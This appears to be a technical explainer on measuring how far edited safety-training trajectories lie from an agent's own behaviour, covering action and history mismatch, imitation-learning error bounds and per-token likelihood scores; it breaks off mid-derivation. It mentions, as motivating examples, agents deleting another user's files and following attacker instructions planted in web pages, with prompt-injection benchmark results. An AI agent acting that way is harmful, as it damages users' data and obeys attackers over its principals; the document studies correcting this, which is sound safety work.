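# Measuring how far edited training trajectories lie from an agent's own behaviour

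## What an edited trajectory is and how it can differ from the agent's own behaviour

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task over several turns. At each turn it writes text, usually short reasoning and a call to a tool such as a command shell or an email client, and then reads what the tool returns. Such agents sometimes act unsafely, for example by deleting files that belong to someone else or following an instruction that an attacker has planted in a web page. One way to correct this is to take the record of a run that went wrong, replace the unsafe step with a safe one, and train the agent on the edited record.

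An agent trained on edited records can do well on those records and still fail to behave safely when it works alone. This may happen when a record contains an action the agent would almost never choose, or a situation it would almost never reach. It is therefore useful to measure, ideally before training, how far the edited records lie from the agent's own behaviour.

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning. An agent's *policy* is the set of probabilities it assigns to its possible next actions, given everything in its context. The *history* is that context at a given turn: the instructions, the agent's earlier outputs and the tool results so far. It corresponds to the "state" in reinforcement learning. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to single tokens (words or pieces of words), with the text so far as the state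 and the next token as the action. A *trajectory* is the full record of one run, including histories, actions and tool results. A *rollout* is a trajectory the agent produced itself, with no one editing or choosing its actions.

In an invented example, an agent is told to free space in a shared folder. It writes 1,200 tokens over 20 turns, and at turn 12 it deletes another user's files. Someone then edits the record so that at turn 12 the agent asks the owner first. The result is an *edited trajectory*, and its first token that differs from the original is the *edit point*.

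Supervised fine-tuning turns such a record into a set of prediction exercises. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, treat each agent turn as one training sample, made up of the history up to that turn and the action that followed. The model reads the history, and the training program looks up the probability the model gives to each token of the recorded action. The loss adds up the negative logarithms:

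$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t}\sum_{k}\log \pi_\theta(a_{t,k}\mid h_t, a_{t,<k})$$

Here $h_t$ is the history at turn $t$, $a_{t,k}$ is the $k$-th token of the action at that turn, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Tool results are part of the history but do not contribute to the loss. The original folder run would yield 20 samples and 1,200 scored tokens. The model never acts during this training, so the history at turn 13 contains whatever the record has at turn 12, even if the model would have written something else there.

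The loss gradient is largest on tokens the model considers unlikely. For a token with probability $p$, the gradient on that token's raw score has size $1-p$, which is 0.1 when the probability is 0.9 and 0.999 when it is 0.001. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes the update in the same way. An improbable correction is therefore not a defect in itself, since the edit would teach the agent little if it already asked the owner nine times out of ten. It remains open whether the corrected behaviour *transfers*, meaning that it appears in the trained agent's own rollouts on tasks outside the training data.

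### How much of the record an edit changes

Researchers have not settled on names for the different edits. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) groups correcting, rewriting, relabelling and editing under "correction". For measuring distance, it is more useful to order the edits by how much of the agent's own run they keep.

The least intrusive edit keeps the agent's history and adds one new action. In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) split harmful tasks into innocent-looking requests and ran agents through them. They cut each trajectory just before the agent's response to the last request and paired that history with a safe action they had checked. They discarded histories in which earlier actions had already done the harm, since no next action could prevent it. Their training adjusts an added encoder, not the agent's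 own parameters, but the data have the same form as fine-tuning data. *AgentBoundary* (2026) edits the reasoning that precedes each action. It replaces unsafe reasoning with a minimally changed safe version, replaces needless refusals with a version that resumes the task, and keeps reasoning that was already safe and useful unchanged.

In the folder case, this edit keeps turns 1 to 11, adds the question to the owner as turn 12, and ends there. Keeping turns 13 to 20 as well would be a mistake, because it would create a record that no run could produce. The agent would ask permission at turn 12 and then, at turn 13, read a tool result confirming that the files were gone.

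One can get a continuation that fits the correction by executing the safe action in the real environment and letting the agent carry on from there. Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026) do this in *MiRL*, during live runs of a small agent that works in a command shell. The agent proposes a step, and a second model flags it if it is likely to lead to failure. A teacher model then writes a replacement from the same history, the system executes it, and the agent takes the next turn. They chose a teacher from the agent's own model family so that the corrections would stay close to what the agent might write. The corrections only keep the run going and expose later errors. The agent is trained by reinforcement learning that starts from the histories just before the errors.

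Tian and colleagues had saved the text of those histories but not the state of the machine. To restore each history, they reran its commands in a fresh container and kept it only if every command returned exactly the recorded output. Of the 640 histories, 219 (34%) passed. The rest failed because time, randomness and network conditions had changed the outputs. Repairing turn 12 of the folder run a day later poses the same problem, because the continuation must start from the folder as it was after turn 11.

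A stronger model can also take over midway and finish the task. Lauffer and colleagues let the agent start, switch to an expert model at a randomly chosen turn, and compute the loss only on the expert's turns. The expert isn't told that another model wrote the earlier part. This method requires a record of which model produced each turn. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), on an agent that operates graphical interfaces, describes an archive in which every step is labelled with the model that executed it. In the folder case, the agent's own text would end at turn 11, and every later turn would be in the expert's style, including how it lists a directory.

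The most intrusive edit rewrites the whole trajectory, and much then depends on whether the tool results are real or simulated. In *EvoIn*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2026) run an agent under improved instructions, have another model rewrite the trajectory as if those instructions had never existed, and then replay it under the original set-up so that the tool results remain real. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), a language model writes a complete trajectory in a single call, including the tool results. For safety data, simulation has the particular advantage that an unsafe action does no real damage when a language model plays the part of the tools (*SafeAgent*, 2025). However, *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) points out that simulated trajectories may be full of invented results. For example, a simulated file owner might give a helpful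 answer at once when a real one may be away.

### Action mismatch and history mismatch

An edited trajectory can be far from the agent's behaviour in two separate ways. Zhao and colleagues distinguish whether a model reaches a given text at all from whether it gives enough probability to a useful next token once there. The same split works for whole turns. Write $d(h)$ for how often the agent arrives at history $h$ in its own rollouts. The frequency with which it arrives at $h$ and then takes action $a$ is

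$$d(h,a) = d(h)\,\pi(a\mid h)$$

and either factor can be close to zero. If $\pi(a\mid h)$ is tiny for the corrected action, given the history in the data, there is *action mismatch*. If the histories in the data are not those the agent reaches in its rollouts, there is *history mismatch*. Both are relative to a *reference policy*, normally the version of the agent about to be trained.

The single-action edit of the folder run can show action mismatch alone. The agent produced turns 1 to 11 itself, so the history is its own, but perhaps it would almost never ask an owner for permission at that point.

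A data variant in *Agentic-DPO* (2026) illustrates history mismatch on its own. It inserts a wrong tool call and its correction into an expert's record, before a step whose target action stays the same. The agent may be very likely to take that action given the altered history, yet never make the inserted mistake in its own work.

*On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) describes a less obvious case. An agent sees its own failed trajectory along with feedback from an automatic checker, then proposes a repaired one. The surviving repairs become training targets, with the failed attempt and the feedback still in the context. Action mismatch should be modest because the agent wrote the repair itself. But the history in the data differs from what the agent meets in ordinary use, where there is no failed attempt or feedback to read.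 This history mismatch is a reason to expect training to go badly but does not guarantee it, and here the training worked at least in part. On held-out tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks through planted instructions, the attack success rate for an 8-billion-parameter model fell from 81.2% to 54.0% after two rounds that also included reinforcement learning.

The two factors also interact, because the probability of an action depends on the history before it. Xu, Chen and Li (2026), in *CLEANER*, study agents that write code, get an error message, and then write a version that runs. They delete the failed attempt from the record and put the working code in its place. The agent wrote the working code after reading an error message that the cleaned record no longer contains, so the code's probability changes, and they recompute it before training. When the working code differs a lot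 from the failed code, they also replace the reasoning, since the old reasoning would no longer match the new code. A data set with every mistake removed contains no histories that include a mistake, so for one of their two models they left 30% of the trajectories unedited to preserve its ability to recover from errors.

Dou and colleagues measured the damage a mismatched record can do. They trained one model on unrewritten trajectories, which still referred to the improved instructions, and tested it under the original set-up. The model cited instructions and tools that did not exist there. On tasks outside the training domains, it ran out of turns in 19.4% of cases, compared with 6.1% for the model trained on rewritten trajectories, and it kept almost none of the improvement.

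Training changes the policy, which complicates any measure of distance. Before training, the agent may rarely reach a history in which it has asked the owner and received an answer. If training succeeds, it will reach such histories routinely. Distance from the reference policy therefore describes the agent before training, and even a correction that goes on to succeed will show some history mismatch after the edit point.

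### Why unfamiliar histories matter

The classical argument comes from imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert's actions from recorded runs. Thinking Machines compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves occur in positions a novice rarely reaches.

Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each wrong step costs at most 1, and the learner, averaged over the steps of the expert's runs, departs from the expert with probability $e$. Until its first error the learner is where the expert would have been, so the error rate $e$ applies. After that it may face a history unlike anything in the data, and nothing limits how often it errs. In the worst case every remaining step goes wrong. If the chance of error is the same at each step, the expected extra cost is at most

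$$e\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) = \frac{e\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

If instead all the errors fall on the first step, the chance of an error there is $Te$ and each error spoils $T$ steps, which gives $T^2e$. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) established this quadratic growth. For 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, isolated errors would spoil 0.2 steps on average, while the two worst cases would spoil 2.1 and 4.

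Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite one such case, a sequence-prediction problem by Kääriäinen. The learner trains with the correct previous output as input but has to use its own previous output at test time. The expected number of mistakes is $\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2e)^{T+1}}{4e} + \frac{1}{2}$. With $T = 20$ steps and a training error of $e = 1\%$, as before, that is about 1.86, roughly nine times the 0.2 mistakes expected from the training error alone.

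The remedy is to train on the histories the learner reaches. DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), the algorithm of Ross and colleagues, first trains a policy on the expert's trajectories. It then runs that policy, asks the expert what it would have done at every state the policy visited, adds the answers to the data, and trains again on everything collected so far. If the learner's error rate is $e$ on its own states, its extra cost is at most $uTe$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert handles all the later steps. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to $T$. With $u=1$, the bound in the example above falls to 0.2.

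This guarantee requires an expert who can be queried at any state the learner reaches and a number of rounds that grows roughly with $uT$. The proof also needs a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not have in their parameters. The size of $u$ matters especially in safety work, because an agent that can easily recover from listing the wrong directory may not be able to recover from deleting another user's files. If $u$ is as large as $T$, the bound is quadratic again. The takeover method of Lauffer and colleagues uses DAgger's idea but, as they acknowledge, lacks its guarantee, because the histories after the switch are no longer the learner's.

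The quadratic worst case is also less general than people often assume. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, looked again at plain imitation of recorded runs, using the logarithmic loss that language models train on. Assume that the expert is deterministic and that the learner's class of policies $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy. Then with $n$ recorded trajectories, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's shortfall in total reward is at most

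$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn. The number of steps does not appear separately. If each step can earn up to 1, then $R=T$ and the shortfall grows linearly, provided the policy uses the same parameters at every step, so that $|\Pi|$ does not grow with $T$. The proof looks at the chance that learner and expert disagree anywhere in a run. That chance is the same whichever of them is driving, because up to the first disagreement their runs are identical. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, performance did not get worse with longer tasks; for text generation the results were mostly similar but less clean.

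A language model trained on edited trajectories does use the logarithmic loss and the same parameters at every turn, but the theorem's other conditions may not hold. Teacher models usually sample their outputs, and Foster and colleagues prove that for experts that act at random, the number of trajectories needed can grow with the square of the task length when every step earns reward. A small agent may be unable to represent a much stronger teacher's policy. The theorem also assumes that the data came from running the expert in the actual environment, which is false when a language model made up the tool results or an editor spliced together steps from different runs. Theory alone therefore does not settle whether a given set of edits will compound errors, so one has to measure. The likelihood of the corrections is how probable the safe actions are under the agent's policy, and coverage is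 whether the data contain histories like those the agent reaches. The spread of the importance weights measures how unequally the recorded trajectories count once they are reweighted to match the agent's own probabilities. The gap between the two safety scores measures how much more safely the agent acts on histories from the data than on histories of its own making.

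## Collecting the agent's rollouts and marking the edits

All of these measures compare the edited records with what the agent does on its own, so they require a sample of its rollouts. Before sampling, the developer has to fix the reference policy. This includes the model's weights and the other things that affect the agent's probabilities, which are the system prompt, the tool definitions, the sampling temperature, the tokenizer and the chat template (the rules that join separate messages into one text, with a marker at the start of each turn). These settings should match the ones the agent will have in actual use, its *deployment*, and should not change until the last measurement.

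Most of these settings belong to the *harness*, the program around the model that builds its context and executes its tool calls. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents inside their deployment harness and records the exact prompt and response for each model call. Rollouts for measurement need the same kind of record, because a harness may summarise earlier turns or pass a subtask to a second copy of the model, and a prompt then no longer simply contains everything that came before it. In the paper's coding runs, only 36% of rollouts formed one continuous sequence, and the average rollout broke into 2.4 sequences.

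Next, the developer samples several rollouts per task at the deployment temperature. If the agent asks the owner's permission in one run out of ten, this behaviour will probably not appear in a single rollout. The probability that it appears at least once is $1-0.9^8$, or 57%, in eight rollouts and 88% in twenty.

A second batch of rollouts on the same tasks, with new random seeds, stays out of the reference sample. Its distance from the first batch shows how much the agent's own rollouts vary, and is the baseline for every later figure. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, show why a raw distance is hard to interpret without a baseline. They split some tokens into two pieces without altering the text and measured how far this moved a training update. On their scale, two updates of equal length at right angles are 1.41 apart. Updates on two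 different, unaltered batches of the same addition task were already 1.16 apart. Splitting about one token in 25 moved the update 0.556 times as far as changing the batch did.

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) do something similar with whole training runs in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They train the same model twice under identical conditions, take the divergence between the two results as a "noise floor", and state other divergences as multiples of it. If 30% of the held-out histories had no close match in the reference sample, a figure of 35% for the edited records would be weak evidence of history mismatch.

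### Labelling tokens and storing their probabilities

Every token in an edited record gets one of four labels. In the folder example, the agent's text in turns 1 to 11 is *copied* and the question to the owner at turn 12 is *edited*. Any text a model writes after that is *regenerated*, and the file listings and the owner's reply are *tool output*. Regenerated text also needs to be marked with the model that wrote it, and tool output with whether a real tool returned it. Without labels, an overall score averages the correction with the rest of the agent's text. If the question takes up 40 of 1,200 agent tokens, it accounts for only about 3% of the tokens in that average.

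The labels should attach to token IDs, the numbers the model produced, because the text alone does not determine them. An ordinary pipeline parses the output, runs the tool and renders the conversation again before the next turn. As *Miles v0.1* (2026) points out, if anything changes along the way, the trainer computes probabilities for a trajectory that never occurred. *ProRL Agent* (2026) stores the IDs and log-probabilities of each message when it is generated, and tokenizes only new messages, such as tool results. *Polar* (2026) works with existing harnesses. It copies generated tokens from the inference software's response, takes all other tokens from the prompt, and marks only the agent's own tokens as trainable.

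Log-probabilities stored for copied text are valid only up to the edit point, so the developer has to rescore any text kept from later turns.

### Deployment prompt and repair prompt

Corrections often come from the agent itself after someone has given it extra information, which changes its probabilities but not its weights. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter model, continuing from failed attempts at reasoning problems, recovered a correct answer in 77% of cases with a reference solution in its context and 37% without one. An unrelated solution gave 32%, so the gain came from the content of the reference and not from the longer prompt. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) likewise treats the same model as a different teacher for each choice of extra context.

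The deployed agent will not have this hint, so leaving it in the context during scoring makes the correction look closer to the agent's behaviour than it is. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) therefore classes text sampled with the extra context as off-policy and text sampled without it as on-policy, even though the same model produces both. *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (2026) warns that a model with privileged information may favour trajectories that are unlikely for the same model without it.

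In FATE ("failure-trajectory evolution"), a method from Yin and colleagues, an agent repairs its own failures. The repair prompt $p_f$ contains the task $x$, the failed trajectory and feedback from the *verifier*, an automatic checker. The feedback covers security, usefulness, needless refusal and the validity of tool calls. The agent writes eight candidate repairs from this prompt. If the task has an executable environment, the system resets the environment, runs each candidate and scores it again. It discards candidates that fall below set thresholds for usefulness, refusal or tool use. It then discards any candidate if another scores at least as well on all four measures and better on at least one.

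The agent samples its repairs from $\pi(\cdot\mid p_f)$, and the supervised loss for an accepted repair $a^*$ is

$$-\log \pi_\theta(a^*\mid p_f)$$

The reinforcement learning stage that follows also samples from $p_f$. In deployment, the agent sees only $x$ and whatever the tools return. Suppose, as an invented example, that the question to the file owner has probability 0.6 right after critical feedback about other people's files, and 0.02 in ordinary use. The loss for that action is then 0.51 under the repair prompt and 3.91 under the deployment prompt. The 0.51 is how much FATE's supervised loss still has to correct. Action mismatch is 3.91, because it concerns the agent's behaviour in deployment.

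Other methods train on the deployment prompt. In the self-distillation methods that *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes, only the teacher copy of the model has the extra information, and the student learns to act from the deployment input alone. With FATE, any improvement in ordinary use has to carry over from the training prompt to the deployment prompt.

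It did to a considerable extent. Yin and colleagues tested on AgentDojo and on held-out tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | AgentDojo: attacks that succeed | AgentDojo: user's task completed under attack | AgentHarm: harmful requests carried out | AgentHarm: valid refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
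| None | 81.2% | 13.2% | 71.9% | 15.6% |
| Own repairs, unfiltered | 62.1% | 28.1% | 28.1% | 62.5% |
| Repairs by an outside model | 56.8% | 34.4% | 17.2% | 73.4% |
| FATE without reinforcement learning | 57.2% | 36.1% | 17.2% | 75.0% |
| FATE | 54.0% | 39.2% | 12.5% | 81.2% |

Across five model families, the attack success rate fell by 24 to 27 percentage points and compliance with harmful requests by 45 to 59. The abstract reports reductions of 33.5% and 82.6% against strong baselines, but those figures match the relative drop from the untrained model. Compared with the best runtime defence tested, a filter on the available tools, training lowered the attack success rate only from 55.2% to 54.0%, though the trained agent completed more of its users' tasks.

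The comparison with an outside model bears most directly on distance. FATE did better than repairs by a stronger model, which Yin and colleagues don't name, but this is thin evidence that repairs close to the agent's own behaviour teach it more. Their description of the outside-model baseline doesn't mention a reinforcement learning stage, and FATE without that stage does about as well as the baseline. If the baseline lacked it, FATE's advantage may come from reinforcement learning rather than from who wrote the repairs. They also don't report how probable either set of repairs was under the deployment prompt.

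### The reference policy moves during training

The training data stay fixed while the policy changes, so a distance measured before training soon goes out of date. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS* (short for "trajectory-mixed supervision"), define a *policy-label divergence* that can be recomputed at any training step $t$:

$$\mathrm{PLD}(\theta_t;q)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_t}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

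Here $q$ is the distribution of the training answers, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when the policy assigns low probability to answers that are common under $q$. With a single reference answer per problem, the divergence becomes the negative log-probability of that answer. The estimate uses problems held out of training.

Khan and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The held-out figure fell from 1.88 before training to 0.44 at step 1,000, then rose to 0.98 at step 5,000, while the training loss fell to 0.04. Accuracy in mathematics kept rising, from 48.1% to 62.4%, but accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions outside the training data, fell from 66.9% to 45.2%. They call the late rise in the held-out figure *mismatch drift*, in which the policy moves towards other answers, often correct ones,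 while the loss keeps pulling it back to the fixed reference.

Ordinary overfitting could also produce the late rise. Most of the drop in ARC-Challenge accuracy came earlier, with accuracy already down to 52.3% at step 1,000, when the held-out figure was at its lowest. Mismatch drift can therefore explain at most about a third of the decline.

Their remedy is to train a fresh copy of the model mainly on answers sampled from ten checkpoints of an earlier training run, while giving the original answers a weight of 25%. In their main comparison, ARC-Challenge accuracy was 65.4% after this training and 42.3% after standard fine-tuning, while accuracy in mathematics was about the same. Using this remedy with safety edits would require checking every sampled answer, because an early checkpoint may still delete the files.

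Whatever caused the decline, the measurements show how quickly a distance can change. The developer should keep the value from before training, because only that value can serve as a prediction, and repeat the measurement at later checkpoints with new rollouts. Each round of FATE is a convenient time to do this, because the method collects new failures from the updated agent. Importance weights also become more unequal as the policy moves away from the one that produced the data.

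### Mistakes that create false distance

Some of the measured distance may come from the measuring procedure rather than the edits. The held-out batch can be used to detect this if it goes through the same conversion to messages, storage, rendering, truncation and scoring as the edited records. The reference policy generated the batch's tokens itself, so their new log-probabilities should agree with those stored during the rollout. The centred log-likelihood, which averages zero on text sampled from the policy, should also stay near zero.

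According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), a model can degrade significantly if its chat template in deployment differs from the one in training by even a missing newline or trailing space. The models' developers render the whole conversation after every generation step and check that the result matches the stored text exactly. Running the same check on the held-out batch finds a template mismatch before any scoring. Templates can also change text from earlier turns. For example, He and colleagues found that the template for Qwen models can remove an earlier marker for the model's reasoning.

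Re-encoding a rollout's text can change its token IDs, even with the same tokenizer. A model may generate "having" as "h" and "aving", and the tokenizer may later split the same word into "hav" and "ing". Comparing the stored IDs of the held-out batch with the new ones shows every such change. When Dong and Qin decoded and re-encoded rollouts from arithmetic tasks, up to 5.2% of rollouts changed, but never more than 0.08% of tokens. That is too little to distort an average over long records, though one changed token could matter in a correction of ten tokens. Their tasks involved no tool calls, whose syntax passes through additional software.

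A teacher model may write its tool calls as JSON, while the agent puts them between tags. Even if the action is the same, the agent assigns low probability to the JSON brackets and quotation marks. To measure this effect, the developer can rewrite calls from the held-out batch in the teacher's syntax, keeping the functions and arguments the same, and record how much their log-probability falls. Converting the teacher's calls to the agent's format before scoring removes this effect.

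If the scoring program truncates long histories, it may drop the early turn in which the agent learned who owned the files, and the question to the owner will then seem unprompted. In the held-out batch, short rollouts will match their stored values, and mismatches will begin at the length where the program starts truncating.

**Different software for inference and training.** Even with identical weights, the program that generates text and the program that trains the model can assign different probabilities to the same token. Li and colleagues separate this effect from real change in the policy. If $q$ is the probability from the inference software, $p_\theta$ the trainer's probability at the current weights and $p_{\text{old}}$ the trainer's probability at the weights that generated the text, then

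$$\log p_\theta-\log q=(\log p_\theta-\log p_{\text{old}})+(\log p_{\text{old}}-\log q)$$

When the developer scores the held-out batch with the reference policy, the weights are the same and the first bracket is zero, so all the disagreement is numerical. Li and colleagues measured a disagreement of about 0.02 nats (units of natural logarithm) per token when the inference software stored the weights in an 8-bit format, and less than 0.001 with a 16-bit format. Over long responses, the 8-bit errors added up to 8.9 nats, which changes the probability of the whole response by a factor of about 7,000. Inference software may also report probabilities from a different distribution than the one it sampled from, for example when it excludes unlikely tokens. The safest approach is to compute every log-probability in the comparison with the training software and use the stored values only as a check.

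The editing step can introduce errors that the held-out batch will not reveal, such as line breaks changed when the editor saves a record. To test for these, the developer can make a null edit by cutting a held-out rollout at some turn and putting the agent's own action back in with the editing tool, then score the result.

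## Scoring how likely the agent finds the correction

One pass of the reference policy over an edited record gives the probability of every token in it, given everything before that token. The *log-likelihood* of a stretch of text is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. Since the logarithms are negative, it is easier to reverse the sign and speak of a cost in nats. A token with probability 0.78 costs 0.25 nats, and one with probability 0.02 costs 3.91. Longer texts cost more in total, so most comparisons use the average cost per token. *Perplexity* is the exponential of that average, as *Jet-Long* (2026), a paper on extending the context of language models, defines it:

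$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log \pi(x_t\mid c_t)\Big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $c_t$ is everything before it. Each token in a text with a perplexity of 50 is, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 equally likely tokens.

Perplexity averages over all tokens, which makes it almost useless for finding an edit. Suppose each of the 1,200 tokens in the folder run has a negative log-probability of 0.25 nats, which gives a perplexity of 1.284. Replacing the token that begins the deletion with a token of probability 0.02 that begins the question to the owner raises the total from 300 nats to 303.66 and perplexity to 1.288. Ordinary text varies by far more than this. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), a paper on detecting machine-written text, reports an experiment in which the token log-likelihoods of ChatGPT-written news texts had a standard deviation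 of about 2.19 nats. If tokens varied independently, the average over 1,200 of them would have a standard deviation of 0.063 nats, about twenty times the 0.003 that the edit adds to the average.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove an extreme version of this in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. They study a model that has to copy a string of zeros and ones. If the model confidently copies a certain string at every length, then at large enough lengths there is another string that it copies wrongly, even though the average per-token loss on the right answer is almost the same for both. The proof covers transformers with commonly used position encodings. In their experiments, one string was all zeros and the other differed only in its last digit. As the strings got longer, the probability of copying that digit correctly collapsed while the two perplexities converged.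 The trend was clean in a small model they trained for the task and noisier in Gemma 3 4B, a general language model. They note that the proof depends mainly on the averaging, and that much the same result would hold for other per-token scores.

### Separate scores for separate parts

Because each token is labelled, a score can average over only some of the tokens. An edited record needs at least three scores: one for the edit point, one for the rest of the corrected action, and one for the continuation. The earlier history stays in the context but is left out of the averages. *Jet-Long* scores long books this way, averaging over 1,024 tokens and using up to 128,000 preceding tokens only as context.

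The edit point needs its own score because averaging over even a short action hides how unlikely it is. If the agent takes this path one time in fifty, the first token of its question to the owner has a surprisal of 3.91 nats. If the other 39 tokens have a surprisal of 0.25 nats each, the whole question averages 0.34 nats, a perplexity of 1.41, which makes it look like only slightly unusual text.

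The token that matters may come after the first one that differs. An editor may begin the corrected turn with "Before" where the agent wrote "Now", even though the token that determines the decision comes in the middle of the sentence. It helps to list the tokens in the corrected action to which the agent assigns the lowest probability and read them in context.

The rest of the action shows whether the agent, once it had begun the correction, could have finished it in these words. The continuation score is computed with the correction already in the context. It reflects what the agent would write if it had asked the owner, so a continuation can be entirely natural even if the agent never asks.

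These scores all depend on the exact wording of the question, and the agent could ask it in many ways, so none of them is the probability that the agent behaves safely. Forty tokens at 0.25 nats each add up to 10 nats, which gives that exact sentence a probability of about 1 in 22,000, even though each token is likely given the ones before it. To estimate how often the agent asks, the developer can restart it from the history after turn 11, sample 100 next actions and count those that ask the owner in any wording. This doesn't require running any tools. If the agent's true rate of asking is 2%, about 13% of such batches would contain no question.

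### Centred log-likelihood

Raw probability doesn't distinguish a token that goes against the agent's firm preference from one that is among many equally good options. For example, two tokens might both have probability 0.02. At the first position, the agent gives 0.98 to a single alternative, such as the start of a delete command. At the second, it is opening a sentence and has 50 equally good ways to do so. Every opening there has probability 0.02, so the token is unsurprising.

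Entropy separates the two. The entropy of the policy's next-token distribution $p_t$ is the average cost of a token sampled from it:

$$H[p_t]=-\sum_{v}p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

It is 0.098 nats with the dominant alternative and 3.91 with the 50 equal options. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, build what they call Distribution Discriminant Theory on the sum of a token's log-probability and this entropy, the *centred log-likelihood*:

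$$\varphi_t=\log p_t(x_t)+H[p_t]$$

The token that goes against the firm preference scores $-3.91+0.098=-3.81$. The sentence opening scores zero.

This quantity was in use before the theory was developed. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) used the gap between a token's negative log-probability and the entropy to choose which tokens a model should generate. *Fast-DetectGPT* used the quantity to detect machine-written text. Its score subtracts the expected log-likelihood, which is minus the entropy, and then divides by the standard deviation, as written out in *Glimpse* (2024). The division raised the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the detector ranks a random machine-written text above a random human one, by only 0.002.

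What Zhang and colleagues add is an argument for why entropy is the right correction. They treat the problem as telling the policy's own samples from foreign text, meaning text from any other source, and they judge a score by its signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{(\text{mean on foreign text}-\text{mean on own samples})^2}{\text{variance on own samples}}$$

The variance of the raw log-likelihood on the policy's own samples comes partly from the random choice of token at each position and partly from differences between contexts in how many plausible tokens they allow. The second part is $\sigma_H^2$. Adding the entropy removes it by making the expected score zero in every context, and the difference between the means stays the same as long as both kinds of text occur in the same contexts. Among all scores that add to $\log p_t(x_t)$ a quantity that depends only on $p_t$, this one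 has the highest ratio.

Removing variation in entropy can greatly reduce the noise. In the ChatGPT texts from *Fast-DetectGPT*, entropy had a standard deviation of 1.61 nats, compared with 2.19 for log-likelihood. If the scoring model had written those texts, variation in entropy would account for 54% of the variance in log-likelihood, and removing it would slightly more than double the signal-to-noise ratio.

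If inference software reports only the most likely tokens, their entropy is usually a good substitute for the full entropy. Diao, Yang and colleagues (*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, 2026) found a correlation of 0.999 between the entropy of the top 20 tokens and the full entropy. The substitute fails when many tokens are plausible, because the entropy of 20 tokens can be at most 3.00. The sentence opening with 50 equally likely options would then score −0.92 instead of zero.

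### What to expect on the agent's own text

When tokens are sampled from the policy, $\log p_t(x_t)$ averages $-H[p_t]$ by the definition of entropy, so $\varphi_t$ averages zero at every position, whatever came before. The running total is therefore a *martingale*, meaning its expected next value equals its present value, so it fluctuates with no tendency to rise or fall.

This holds only if the probabilities in the formula are the ones the sampler used. Zhang and colleagues took mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in eight attempts and sampled new answers at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. Their scores averaged +0.067, +0.052 and +0.012 respectively, probably because a low temperature favours likely tokens, while the score used the unadjusted probabilities. A developer can apply the deployment temperature before computing both terms, or compare edited records with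 the held-out batch of rollouts instead of with zero. If the sampler also excludes unlikely tokens, only the comparison with the held-out batch works, because a correction containing an excluded token would have probability zero.

Since the total only wanders, large negative totals should be rare on the agent's own text. Zhang and colleagues limit each score to the range from $-B$ to $B$ and use a standard inequality for martingales to show that, over $L$ tokens,

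$$\text{chance of a total of }-\gamma\text{ or lower}\;\le\;\exp\left(-\frac{3\gamma^2}{6V+2B\gamma}\right)$$

with $V$ standing for the summed variances of the token scores. Take the 1,200 tokens of the folder run, and assume a variance of 0.5 per token and $B=10$. A total of −100 or lower, which is an average of −0.083, would then occur in fewer than one rollout in 200.

The centred total can detect a record written in somebody else's style, but not a single edit. Under the same assumptions, the total has a standard deviation of about 24, and the edit contributes −3.81. Centring removes the variation between contexts, but the rest of the record still dilutes the edit's contribution, so the edit point, action and continuation still need separate scores.

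### Foreign text can score zero or higher

The error bound limits how often the agent's own text looks foreign, but it does not guarantee that foreign text will look foreign. Zhang and colleagues address this with a second proposition, which states that if the tokens come from another distribution $q$, the expected score equals minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $q$ from $p$, so it is never positive.

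The algebra gives something else. The average cost under $p$ of tokens drawn from $q$ is the entropy of $q$ plus the divergence, a standard identity that *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) writes out. Substituting it into the definition of the score gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\varphi]=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)+H(p)-H(q)$$

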